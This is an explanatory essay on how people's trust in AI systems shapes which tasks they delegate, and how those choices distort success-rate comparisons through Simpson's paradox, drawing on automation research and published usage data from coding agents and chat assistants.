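# How Trust in an AI System Affects the Tasks It Is Given, and What This Does to Evaluation

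## Trust, delegation and the mix of tasks

Much of the evidence about how well AI systems work comes from records of ordinary use, such as the share of an assistant's answers that people keep or the share of a coding agent's changes that a software project accepts. Unlike results on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, these records depend on which tasks users choose to give each system. If people give harder tasks to the systems they trust more, and check that work less, the records reflect those choices as well as the systems' ability. A better system's record can then look the same as a weaker system's, or worse.

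Suppose a firm uses two assistants, A and B, and gives each a hundred tasks. The staff trust B more, so B gets most of the hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Assistant B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

B is better at both kinds of task but scores 15 points lower overall, so a manager who saw only the last column would drop the better assistant.

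The arithmetic is simple. An overall success rate is an average of the rates on each kind of task, weighted by how much of each kind the system received:

overall rate = (share of easy tasks × success on easy tasks) + (share of hard tasks × success on hard tasks)

For A this gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, and for B it gives 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. A's average is higher because its better figure has a weight of 0.8, while B's better figure has a weight of only 0.2. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups.

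A reversal can happen only if the assistants receive different proportions of easy and hard tasks. With equal proportions, an assistant that is better on both kinds of task is also better overall. The gap between scores on easy and hard tasks must also be large compared with the gap between the assistants. Here A scores 90% on easy tasks and B scores 60% on hard ones, so the mix can decide the ranking. If B had scored 92% on hard tasks, no division of the work could have put A ahead. With the actual scores and A's mix unchanged, B matches A overall when hard tasks make up about 37% of B's tasks, and does worse than A when the share is higher.

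The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which the probability of a full reversal in tables of random numbers was no more than about 3%. This offers little reassurance when people assign the work, because they don't assign it at random.

### Kidney stones and pull requests

The standard documented case comes from surgery. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, no stones remained or only fragments smaller than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation, succeeded in 83% of another 350. Steven Julious and Mark Mullee later used the data to illustrate Simpson's paradox, and the study's first author answered them in a letter,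 Charig (1995), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*. The figures by stone size, which Léon Bottou sets out in *Confounding* (2018), reverse the ranking:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole operation | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of the keyhole patients. Bottou explains that doctors avoided open surgery, because of its risk of complications, unless the stones were very large. Within each stone size, the two treatments' success rates differ by only 6 and 4 points, and two of the four groups have fewer than 90 patients, so the study is weak evidence that open surgery was the better operation. It is much stronger evidence that doctors sent different patients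 to the two treatments, and that this alone could change the ranking.

Stone size is a confounder here, a factor that influences both which treatment a patient gets and how the treatment turns out. "Selection effect" is a broader term for any distortion that arises because someone chose the cases instead of drawing them at random.

With AI systems, the counterpart of stone size is task difficulty, which is how likely a fixed reference system or person is to fail at a task. The reference must stay fixed because grading tasks by each assistant's own failures would label a task hard because it had gone wrong, making the comparison circular. Analysts often use the time a skilled person needs as a stand-in for difficulty. A system's task mix is the proportions of easy and hard, routine and high-stakes tasks that it receives. Stakes are separate from difficulty, since paying an invoice is easy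 but can still be expensive to get wrong. The deployment distribution is a fuller description that covers which tasks a system receives in real use and how often it receives each one.

Software development offers real figures because coding agents often submit their work in public. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an agent proposes a change as a "pull request", which the project's maintainers accept or reject. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests that five agents submitted between late 2024 and mid-2025. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features, a wider gap than is usual between agents on the same kind of task. Maintainers may review documentation more leniently, so acceptance is an imperfect guide to difficulty. The agents also had different mixes of tasks. New features made up 52.5%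 of the work of Anthropic's Claude Code, while bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's.

Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate of the five on new features and on documentation, but its overall rate was 71.9%, lower than the 77.9% for OpenAI's Codex. The parallel with assistants A and B is only partial, because Codex did better on bug fixes. The Claude Code figures are also based on only 139 pull requests.

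Dividing the data once does not guarantee the right answer. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from the same five agents to see whether human involvement helped. Overall, 53.8% of requests with a line crediting a co-author, usually a human, were merged, compared with 79.8% of those without one. But for four of the five agents, requests with the line merged more often, by as much as 41.2 percentage points for Copilot. The overall result was reversed because Codex supplied almost two thirds of the requests, had a high merge rate and hardly ever included the line.

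The new answer also weakened when Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same project. The advantage of co-authored work by the agent Devin shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6. When they also left out requests that consisted of a single saved change, the advantage for Copilot shrank to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. Only 38 of Copilot's remaining requests had no co-author, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Bottou raises the same concern about the kidney stone example. The availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of operation and its result, and a table sorted by stone size would not show this.

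### Trust, reliance and delegation

Neither study of pull requests measured how much programmers trusted each agent. Task mixes can differ for many reasons, including price, habit and the projects in which people use a tool, so determining the role of trust requires separate evidence and terms that distinguish belief from behaviour.

Trust here means a person's belief that a system will do a given task well enough without close checking. Reliance is acting on that belief by using the system's output or letting it take actions. Delegation means handing a task, or the decisions within it, to the system.

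Research on older kinds of automation, such as autopilots, already separated belief from behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action. They treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the action. Operators who trust a machine may still not use it, because they have no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also describes a classic model in which people weigh confidence in their own skill directly against their trust in the system. Conversely, a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

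*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a small experiment on how closely trust and delegation are related. The 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, each watched seven short videos and inspected an answer about each video that the study presented as an AI's. After each answer, they rated their trust on a five-point scale and said what they would do with a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate fully. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high.

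Even so, participants chose checking in 58.7% of the 392 trials and full delegation in about 12%. They chose checking in 37 of the 64 trials with the highest trust rating. These were stated intentions about a hypothetical task, and people with a deadline and real work to hand over may behave differently. But a trust score from a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people delegate and how they supervise it.

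### From belief to comparison

Trust affects a system's record through a chain of steps:

belief about the system → choice of task → instructions and supervision → outcome → recorded outcome → comparison

A programmer uses two coding assistants, A and B, and has come to believe that B is dependable. She gives B the redesign of a payment module and leaves small repairs to A. She writes out every step for A, but her two-line brief for B is underspecified, because it omits details that determine whether the result is acceptable. She reads all of A's changes and only skims B's, so B gets less supervision, which includes approving, watching, interrupting or checking the system's work. Whether the redesign succeeds depends on B's ability, but also on how difficult the job is, how little the brief specifies and which errors she catches.

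Recording the outcome is a further step, and the record can misstate what happened. More than half of Copilot's pull requests without a co-author were labelled as unfinished drafts. In a count of merges, every unmerged draft is a failure, and when Yu and colleagues left the drafts out, the merge rate for this group rose from 6.2% to 13.3%. Light supervision can make recorded results look better than they were, since faults that nobody looks for may never be recorded. B's figure is compared with A's only after all these steps.

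Sorting the tasks by difficulty, or recomputing both rates on a common task mix (standardisation), deals with only one of these steps. Bottou states the assumption that makes the table by stone size more believable than the overall rates, which is that the result depends on the patient's condition and the procedure in the same way however doctors choose between procedures. Trust in an AI system can break that assumption. People may give different instructions for two equally hard tasks, and check the work more or less closely, depending on which assistant receives them. B's 60% on hard tasks would then be its success rate under light supervision, and A's 50% its rate under close supervision. Lee and See observe that, among people working together, trust "supplants supervision" where direct observation becomes impractical. If the same holds for AI systems, the gap between A and B on equally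 hard tasks could understate B's advantage.

A system's success rate then affects how much people trust it. Suppose the manager treats B's 67% as a measure of its ability, and the staff start giving it easier work. On A's old mix of 80 easy and 20 hard tasks, B scores 88%. Its rate has risen by 21 points although the system has not changed, and anyone following the monthly figures might attribute the rise to a software update. The staff may then trust B again and send it harder work, which lowers its rate.

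It takes data to tell whether trust makes a system's record look worse or better. Cautious users may give a system only the tasks they are sure it can do. If the firm's staff had been wary of B because it was new, they might have given it A's easy mix and left the hard mix to A. B would then have scored 88% and A 58%, a gap of 30 points between assistants that differ by 5 points on easy tasks and 10 on hard ones. Chiatti and colleagues suggest that people may keep risky or personally meaningful tasks for themselves even when they trust a system, and may delegate to a less trusted one when they are tired or short of time.

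The mix of software tasks did not shift in the same direction for every agent either. Pinna and colleagues found that new features, which had one of the lower acceptance rates among kinds of work, made up a growing share of Devin's and Copilot's pull requests over the months they observed, and a shrinking share of Codex's. Devin's overall acceptance rate rose despite its growing share of new features, so the rise may understate how much Devin improved.

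Users can also be wrong about what a system does well. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them, because people misjudge what those models can do.

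## How people decide what to hand to an AI

The classic model of when people hand work to a machine comes from research on industrial automation. In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that operators tend to switch on an automatic controller when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own skill, and to run the machine by hand when their self-confidence is higher. Trust and self-confidence can both change from one task to the next, so a programmer may trust an assistant equally with two jobs and hand over only the one she doubts she can do herself.

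### Trust against self-confidence

The early evidence came from a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments on how operators divided the work between the controllers and themselves. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials instead of all at once. In the second, Lee fitted a statistical model that predicted use of the controllers from trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias for or against automation. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use, and a third experiment with different faults gave a similar result. Because the model included that bias, these percentages do not measure the influence of trust and self-confidence alone.

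Results from this kind of simulation have not always been replicated. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists a failed 2021 attempt to repeat a related pasteuriser experiment by Muir and Moray (1996). The new data did not fit the original pattern. Lee's findings came from different experiments, so the failure does not overturn them, but it is a reason to look for support in newer work.

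People can also misjudge their own ability or the system's. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that performed exactly as well as they did. Fügener and colleagues (2022) found that people delegated badly to an AI because they misjudged their own ability. Such errors lead people to keep hard tasks that the system would do better, or to hand over tasks they could have done well.

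Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches what a system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. People may also trust a system as a whole or trust each of its functions separately. Someone who trusts every function equally will hand over the work the system does badly along with the work it does well.

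Trust also affects how much people learn about whether a system works. An operator who distrusts a pump controller at first is less likely to switch it on, and so has little chance to see it work. Lee and See argue that a small difference in initial trust can grow in this way, until one operator leaves everything to the automation and another does everything by hand. Two equally skilled colleagues could likewise end up giving the same AI quite different work.

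### How experience changes trust

In the pasteuriser experiments, a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in other, independent controllers. A general-purpose AI system offers all its functions through the same interface, which makes it harder to judge each function separately.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment in which 240 American adults used one simulated assistant for three kinds of task, in random order. The researchers scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time when detecting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

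Participants' opinions of the AI carried over from task to task. Those who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief about 3 points higher, after the researchers adjusted for some people giving higher ratings throughout. The researchers treated any carryover as irrational because they had set the AI's accuracy on each task separately. That standard is too strict for ordinary life, where a model that is good at planning travel may well be good at other things. But carryover may also lead someone to give a chatbot a calculation only because they like its prose.

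Within each task, the researchers compared participants with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For this experiment it takes a simple form:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (weight of the starting belief + number of outcomes seen)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight is the number of earlier observations that the starting belief counts as. The researchers inferred it by asking participants how one right or one wrong answer would change their belief. Suppose someone starts at 60%, with a weight of four observations, and sees the assistant make a mistake. Her belief should fall by 0.6 ÷ 5, or 12 percentage points, to 48%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribes, which would leave her at 54%.

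If users of real systems learn this slowly, the tasks they give a new version will partly reflect their opinion of the old one. People also differ in how accurate they first expect the assistant to be. Their initial estimates of its accuracy were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point measure of general trust in automation.

Both parts of Lee and Moray's comparison predicted what participants did. Ten extra points of belief in the assistant raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and ten extra points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%, each with the other held constant. The experiment supports the classic account with a much larger sample and a more modern system, though participants decided only who would answer a question, not which questions to bring.

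Slow learning seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, the well-known finding that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors, even when it outperforms humans. Part of the explanation may be that some errors reduce trust more than others. Lee and See describe a study in which an in-car navigation aid's mistakes damaged trust more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reached a similar conclusion in a 2006 paper about automation that fails at tasks its operators find easy.

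One reason, according to Dreyfuss and Raux, is that people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI, so they expect a system that fails at an easy task to do even worse at difficult ones. This is often wrong, since an AI can miscount the letters in a word and still write a working program. Researchers call the way people generalise from one answer to other questions the human generalization function. Because of it, people may respond to one silly mistake by withholding hard tasks that the system would do well.

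Trust also depends on how predictable a system's faults are. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large but constant one, and people will keep using faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A user who has learned where an assistant goes wrong can keep delegating to it and work around the weakness.

### Trust and the quality of the work

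Participants in the belief-updating experiment learned the right answer after every round, but people who use AI at work often have to judge the result for themselves. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers do this at a large technology company. They had 30 minutes and a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm.

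The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute. On its own, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions. This was circular, so the model's apparent accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless.

Before the session, participants answered four questions about their trust in AI and their comfort with delegating to it. Those who reported more trust tended to be more confident in the finished work (rank correlation 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match) and more satisfied. Trust was not significantly related to how complete the work was or how valid the graders judged it to be. Of the 15 participants who got as far as building a model, 11 built a circular one, and none of the 11 noticed.

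The evidence is only suggestive because the study had just 20 participants, all from one company. Only 17 pieces of work received a validity score, and in a sample that small a correlation has to be close to 0.5 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality. Trusting participants also tended to have more expertise in data science, which may account for some of their confidence. If the finding holds more widely, people who trust an AI will often still trust it after a session, whatever the quality of the work, and will have little reason to give it easier tasks next time.

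Ma and colleagues also found that people described their delegation inaccurately. Participants with less data-science expertise said they usually stayed about one level more involved, on a five-level scale, than the researchers observed. Seven of the 12 overstated their involvement and none understated it. They were describing their usual work but were observed on an unfamiliar task, which could explain some of the gap. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about surveys and interviews, which supply most of the evidence on why people delegate.

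### Motives other than expected success

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and interviewed 53 of them, about their use of the company's AI model, Claude. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. When deciding what to hand over, they considered many things besides Claude's chance of success.

Engineers favoured tasks that were much easier to check than to do, and self-contained parts of a project. They also gave Claude throwaway code for debugging or research, where quality mattered little. Boredom was another motive. On average, respondents said that 44% of their Claude-assisted work was tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves, and one engineer reported being less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was.

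Some engineers delegated tasks they lacked the skills for, usually when they also thought the task was simple. One who did not know Linux well gave Claude infrastructure problems because most of them were not difficult. Others preferred to use Claude within their own expertise, where they could recognise a bad answer. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

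Engineers kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation. Some also kept tasks they could finish faster than they could explain. One rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes, and another had too much unwritten knowledge of the team's code to put into a prompt. A third sometimes kept problems that Claude could certainly solve, to stay in practice.

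People also used Claude for work that would not have happened otherwise. Respondents estimated that such tasks made up 27% of what they did with Claude. Examples included nice-to-have data dashboards and experiments that would not have been worth running by hand. Claude's record therefore includes tasks that were never part of a person's workload.

The respondents work for the company that makes Claude and did not answer anonymously, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part. Their account dates from when Claude Opus 4 was one of the company's two most capable models. The motives they listed will probably stay accurate longer than the line they drew between tasks to delegate and tasks to keep.

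*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with some experience of AI about how much of various tasks they would want an AI agent to do. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). Ratings were 0.47 points higher for each extra point of trust in the agent, measured on a five-point scale. They were also 0.16 points higher among people who had already used AI for the same task, and 0.07 points higher for each point of expected financial savings. They were 0.08 points lower for each point of worry that life would become less fulfilling.

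Respondents rated their trust and their preferences in the same sitting, and the agents were hypothetical, so a favourable impression of a scenario could have raised both ratings. About a quarter of the usable written answers asked for partial delegation, with an agent that would both carry out a task and work alongside the user. One person, for example, wanted it to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming.

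The survey gives only mixed support to the idea that people delegate when little is at stake. Respondents wanted the most automation for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.51), which fits the idea. But they wanted about as much automation for medicine and physical health (1.95) as for creative work (1.93). Respondents' ratings of how much a task affected their own long-term well-being, or that of people they cared about, did not predict their preferences once the analysis included trust and the other factors.

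People may care more about whether they can catch or undo a mistake than about how high the stakes are. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Trust dropped most sharply, to 3.10 out of 5, when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. The students' wish for the agent to ask before acting was also strongest for this task, at 4.65. Checking which version of an assignment to submit carried higher stakes but did not produce the same reaction. A student can look at the chosen file before submitting it but cannot recall a sent email. Only the email task combined an irreversible action with an outside audience, so the students may have been reacting to something else about writing to a professor.

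Habit and curiosity may also play a part. In the video experiment by Chiatti and colleagues, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each task, even after the researchers adjusted for trust. They had not designed the study to separate learning from fatigue or growing familiarity, and they call the result exploratory. Lee and See note that operators sometimes use automation to find out how it behaves, and accept worse results while they do. As an experiment, one Anthropic engineer let Claude make the first attempt at almost every coding problem.

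### The trust progression

Many of the Anthropic engineers said they had delegated increasingly complex tasks over time, a pattern Anthropic calls a trust progression. One began by asking basic questions about the programming language Rust and later used Claude Code for all their coding.

Another engineer compared the process to learning to rely on Google Maps. They first used it only for unknown routes, then for routes where they did not know the last mile, and eventually for their daily commute, taking whatever detour it suggested. Similarly, they at first asked Claude for database queries in SQL, which they did not know, but not for programs in Python, which they knew.

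Both engineers came to trust Claude more, but one delegated harder tasks over time and the other easier ones. The Rust learner went from asking simple questions to handing over entire programming jobs. The map user started with routes that were hard to find unaided and ended with the most familiar drive of the week.

These stories do not show how much of the change in delegation came from growing trust and how much from better models. An engineer who gave Claude harder work in August 2025 than a year earlier was also using a better model. Many of those interviewed said they reconsider the limit of what they delegate as models improve.

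### When trust brings harder tasks

Lee and Moray's comparison can explain both progressions. Suppose an engineer hands over a task whenever she thinks Claude is more likely than she is to succeed. The table gives invented figures for an area of programming she knows well and one she does not.

| Task | Her own chance of success | Claude's chance, as she sees it at first | Claude's chance, as she sees it later |
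|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar area, easy | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Familiar area, hard | 70% | 50% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar area, easy | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Unfamiliar area, hard | 40% | 60% | 70% |

Her trust rises in both areas, but the effect on the task mix depends on which tasks she had been keeping for herself. In the familiar area she first delegates only the easy task and later adds the hard one, so Claude's work there becomes harder on average. Claude's work becomes easier in the unfamiliar area, where she delegates the hard task first and adds the easy one later.

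A task that is hard for the person delegating it may be easy by a fixed standard. For example, a Python programmer may be unable to write an SQL query that a database specialist could write in two minutes. If she delegates what she can't do herself, she may send Claude work that a specialist would consider routine.

The other motives affect difficulty in different ways:

| Motive | Likely effect on the tasks a system receives |
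|---|---|
| The user lacks the skill | Harder for that user, but often routine for a specialist |
| The result is easy to check | Could go either way, since some hard problems have answers that are quick to test |
| Mistakes would cost little | Usually easier, though low stakes also make it safe to try something hard |
| The task is boring | Easier, because repetitive work is mostly routine |
| Explaining the task takes effort | Fewer very short tasks, and fewer that depend on unwritten knowledge |
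| The user enjoys the task or wants to stay in practice | Easier, if the interesting problems are the hard ones |
| The user wants to see what the system can do | Close to the user's normal mix of work |

These effects are inferences from what people reported, since none of the studies measured difficulty separately for each motive. Trust probably affects some motives more than others. A user who trusts a system more can give it work that is hard to check or where mistakes would be serious. Boredom and enjoyment depend less on trust. An engineer who delegates mainly to escape tedium could trust Claude completely and still send it mostly easy work. The average complexity of Claude Code tasks at Anthropic rose between February and August 2025, so the motives that lead people to delegate harder work seem to have had the greater effect there.

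## Evidence that more trusted systems receive harder work

Several companies that run AI systems have published large studies of what people ask for, but none of the datasets records how much a person trusted the system when choosing a task. Analysts therefore use the date, the model a person chose and how long the person has been a user as stand-ins for trust. Trust may well grow with time and be highest for the best model, but these measures also reflect other differences. Models improve with time, the best model usually costs the most, and people who keep using a product differ from those who give it up.

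The studies estimate difficulty indirectly too. In most of them, a language model estimates from each conversation how complex the task is, how long a skilled person would need, or how many years of schooling a reader would need to follow the prompt. Others use a monetary measure, such as the hourly wage of people who normally do the task. Wages are a rough measure of difficulty. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that conversations about pharmacists' tasks involved about a twentieth as much text.

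### Changes over time

Besides surveying its staff, Anthropic analysed 200,000 transcripts of their work with Claude Code from February and August 2025. A model rated each task from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for work that would take an expert weeks or months. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 3.8. A typical task at the lower rating was fixing an error in loading a Python module, and one at the higher rating was building a system to store results for reuse. Building new features grew from 14% to 37% of use, and design and planning grew from 1% to 10%.

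These figures describe the mix of tasks, not the amount of work, because Anthropic sampled the two months proportionately. The ratings could also have risen without any change in the requests if the rating model took Claude's answers into account, since more elaborate answers from a better Claude could have made the same request look more complex.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also covers customers, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. It is unclear whether these changes made the work harder overall. Better models may leave fewer bugs to fix, and Pinna and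 colleagues found that project maintainers accept documentation more readily than new features.

The estimated value of the work is more informative. Anthropic used real job postings to estimate what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. Value also rose within each of the main kinds of work, by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so a change in the kinds of work people did cannot explain the whole increase. Still, a freelance price reflects the length of a job and the scarcity of a skill as well as difficulty, and Anthropic calls its estimates coarse. The study also leaves out automated use with no person in the conversation, which is a substantial share of activity.

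OpenAI's data show a similar trend. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, examined a 0.1% sample of individual Codex accounts whose owners had let OpenAI train on their data. A model estimated how long each task would take an experienced person without AI. The share of active users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. The share who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

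When the researchers tested the same model on 1,000 competitive programming problems, its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. This is enough to separate simple tasks from complicated ones, at least in programming, but not to measure any one task precisely.

A bigger problem is that people who send more requests are more likely to send at least one long one, even if their mix of tasks stays the same. If a fraction p of requests are long and a user sends n of them, then:

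chance of at least one long request = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p had stayed fixed, each user would have had to send about 2.8 times as many requests to produce the rise from 35.4% to 70.2%. That increase would have raised the share of users sending an eight-hour request from 2.1% to about 6%, but the actual share rose to 25.6%. The calculation wrongly assumes that all users are alike, but it suggests that the mix of requests shifted towards long tasks.

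Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reports that low-complexity messages rose by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%. The ratio of complex to simple messages therefore rose by about 38%.

Cursor has also published a measure that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. The share of pull requests with at least 1,000 changed lines grew from 8% to 13.8% between January 2025 and May 2026. This increase is consistent with people handing over larger tasks, though large changes are not always difficult.

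### Choice of model

Comparing models in the same week avoids the problem that models improve over time. Anthropic (2026) did this for 5 to 12 February 2026, when Opus was its most capable class of model and the most expensive to run. Paying users of Claude.ai, the company's chat service, used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational tasks. Across occupations, the share of conversations that used Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 in the task's hourly wage. On the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, the share rose by 2.8 points.

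These differences are small. Marketing managers earn about $80 an hour and editors about $37, so the slopes imply that Opus's share would be about 6 points higher for the managers' tasks on Claude.ai and 12 points higher on the API. In the invented example of assistants A and B, B's share was 60 points higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. The real gap in Opus's share between hard and easy tasks could be larger than the wage figures imply, because wages are only a loose measure of difficulty.

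People may choose Opus for well-paid work because they trust it more, but price or usage limits could produce the same pattern. Someone who trusted Opus with everything might still save it for hard tasks to avoid reaching her usage limit. Developers using the API pay according to how much text the model processes, and their choice of model follows wages almost twice as closely as that of people who are chatting. This would be expected if price mattered, although developers may also compare models more carefully. *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter on the software industry, suggests that more companies may get developers to use cheaper models for less critical work.

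Differences between users probably also contribute. In Anthropic's comparison by occupation, Opus handled 34% of software developers' tasks on Claude.ai, whereas it handled 55% of computing tasks among paying users. The comparison by occupation therefore seems to include free accounts, which did not have access to every model. If people with well-paid work are more likely to subscribe, part of the slope reflects who had access to Opus.

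The product through which people use a model also affects the tasks it receives. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that people used Opus for 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in its chat service and Cowork, its agent for office work. A model that people use mostly through a coding agent will receive long programming jobs, even if individual users never compare it with another model.

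### Length of use

In the February 2026 data, Anthropic found that the schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year for each additional year since sign-up. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations for people who had joined a year earlier and 44% for the newest users. Long-standing users were more likely to ask for help with AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up, while newer users more often asked for haikus, sports scores and ideas for party food.

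Anthropic compared different people at one time and did not follow the same people as they gained experience, so its comparison does not establish that people bring harder tasks as they learn to trust Claude. Those who signed up in 2023 or 2024 may have been programmers and researchers who brought difficult work from the first day.

Survivorship can also raise the average difficulty of prompts over time, even if no user's prompts change. Suppose 100 people join. Half write prompts that need 14 years of schooling, and half are casual users whose prompts need 10, so the average is 12. A year later, half of the casual users have left, and everyone else asks the same kinds of question as before. The average among the remaining 75 has risen to 12.7, entirely because of departures. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects to separate their effects from those of learning as it collects more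 data.

### Harder tasks for each user, easier tasks on average

The average complexity of tasks on Claude.ai fell slightly between November 2025 and February 2026. The schooling needed to understand a prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. The average hourly wage for the tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90. Complexity rose on one measure, because the tasks became slightly less feasible for a person without AI.

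This decline could occur even if every existing user brought harder work. The figures below are invented, except for the two averages in the last column, and assume that each user has the same number of conversations.

| | Existing users | New users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | 100 people, 12.2 years | None | 12.2 years |
| February | 100 people, 12.4 years | 50 people, 10.9 years | 11.9 years |

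Existing users' prompts become more demanding, but new users' simpler prompts lower the average difficulty. Anthropic does report more casual users from around February, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations.

Other changes contributed to the fall. Coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, whose traffic Anthropic counts under the API. A programmer who switches removes her hardest tasks from the Claude.ai figures, so her remaining conversations look easier even if she gives Claude harder work overall. The average value of tasks on the API has risen over the same series of reports.

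A company that tracks only its average user could therefore conclude that people were becoming more cautious when they were becoming more ambitious. It could also make the opposite mistake if casual users leave, because the average task then becomes harder even though nobody has delegated anything new.

### Explanations other than trust

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares how the same people used two Perplexity products: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out tasks. Yang and colleagues found that people sent Computer broader and more demanding requests, often with several connected tasks in one. They classified 76% of Computer requests as needing higher-order thinking, such as evaluating or creating something, compared with 55% of Search requests. About 23% of Computer requests involved a type of task that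 the same users had never sent to Search.

Each dataset makes some explanations less likely and leaves others open:

| Evidence | Less likely as the whole explanation | Still possible without a change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, 2025 | An influx of casual users | Better models, new ways for teams to use the tool |
| Claude Code sessions | A shift between kinds of work | Better models, different users, product changes |
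| Codex accounts | More requests per user | Better models, different users, product changes |
| Cursor companies | More messages of every kind | Better models, reorganised work |
| Opus compared with other models | Improvement of models over time | Price, usage limits, different users |
| Length of use | Improvement of models over time | Early adopters, survivorship |
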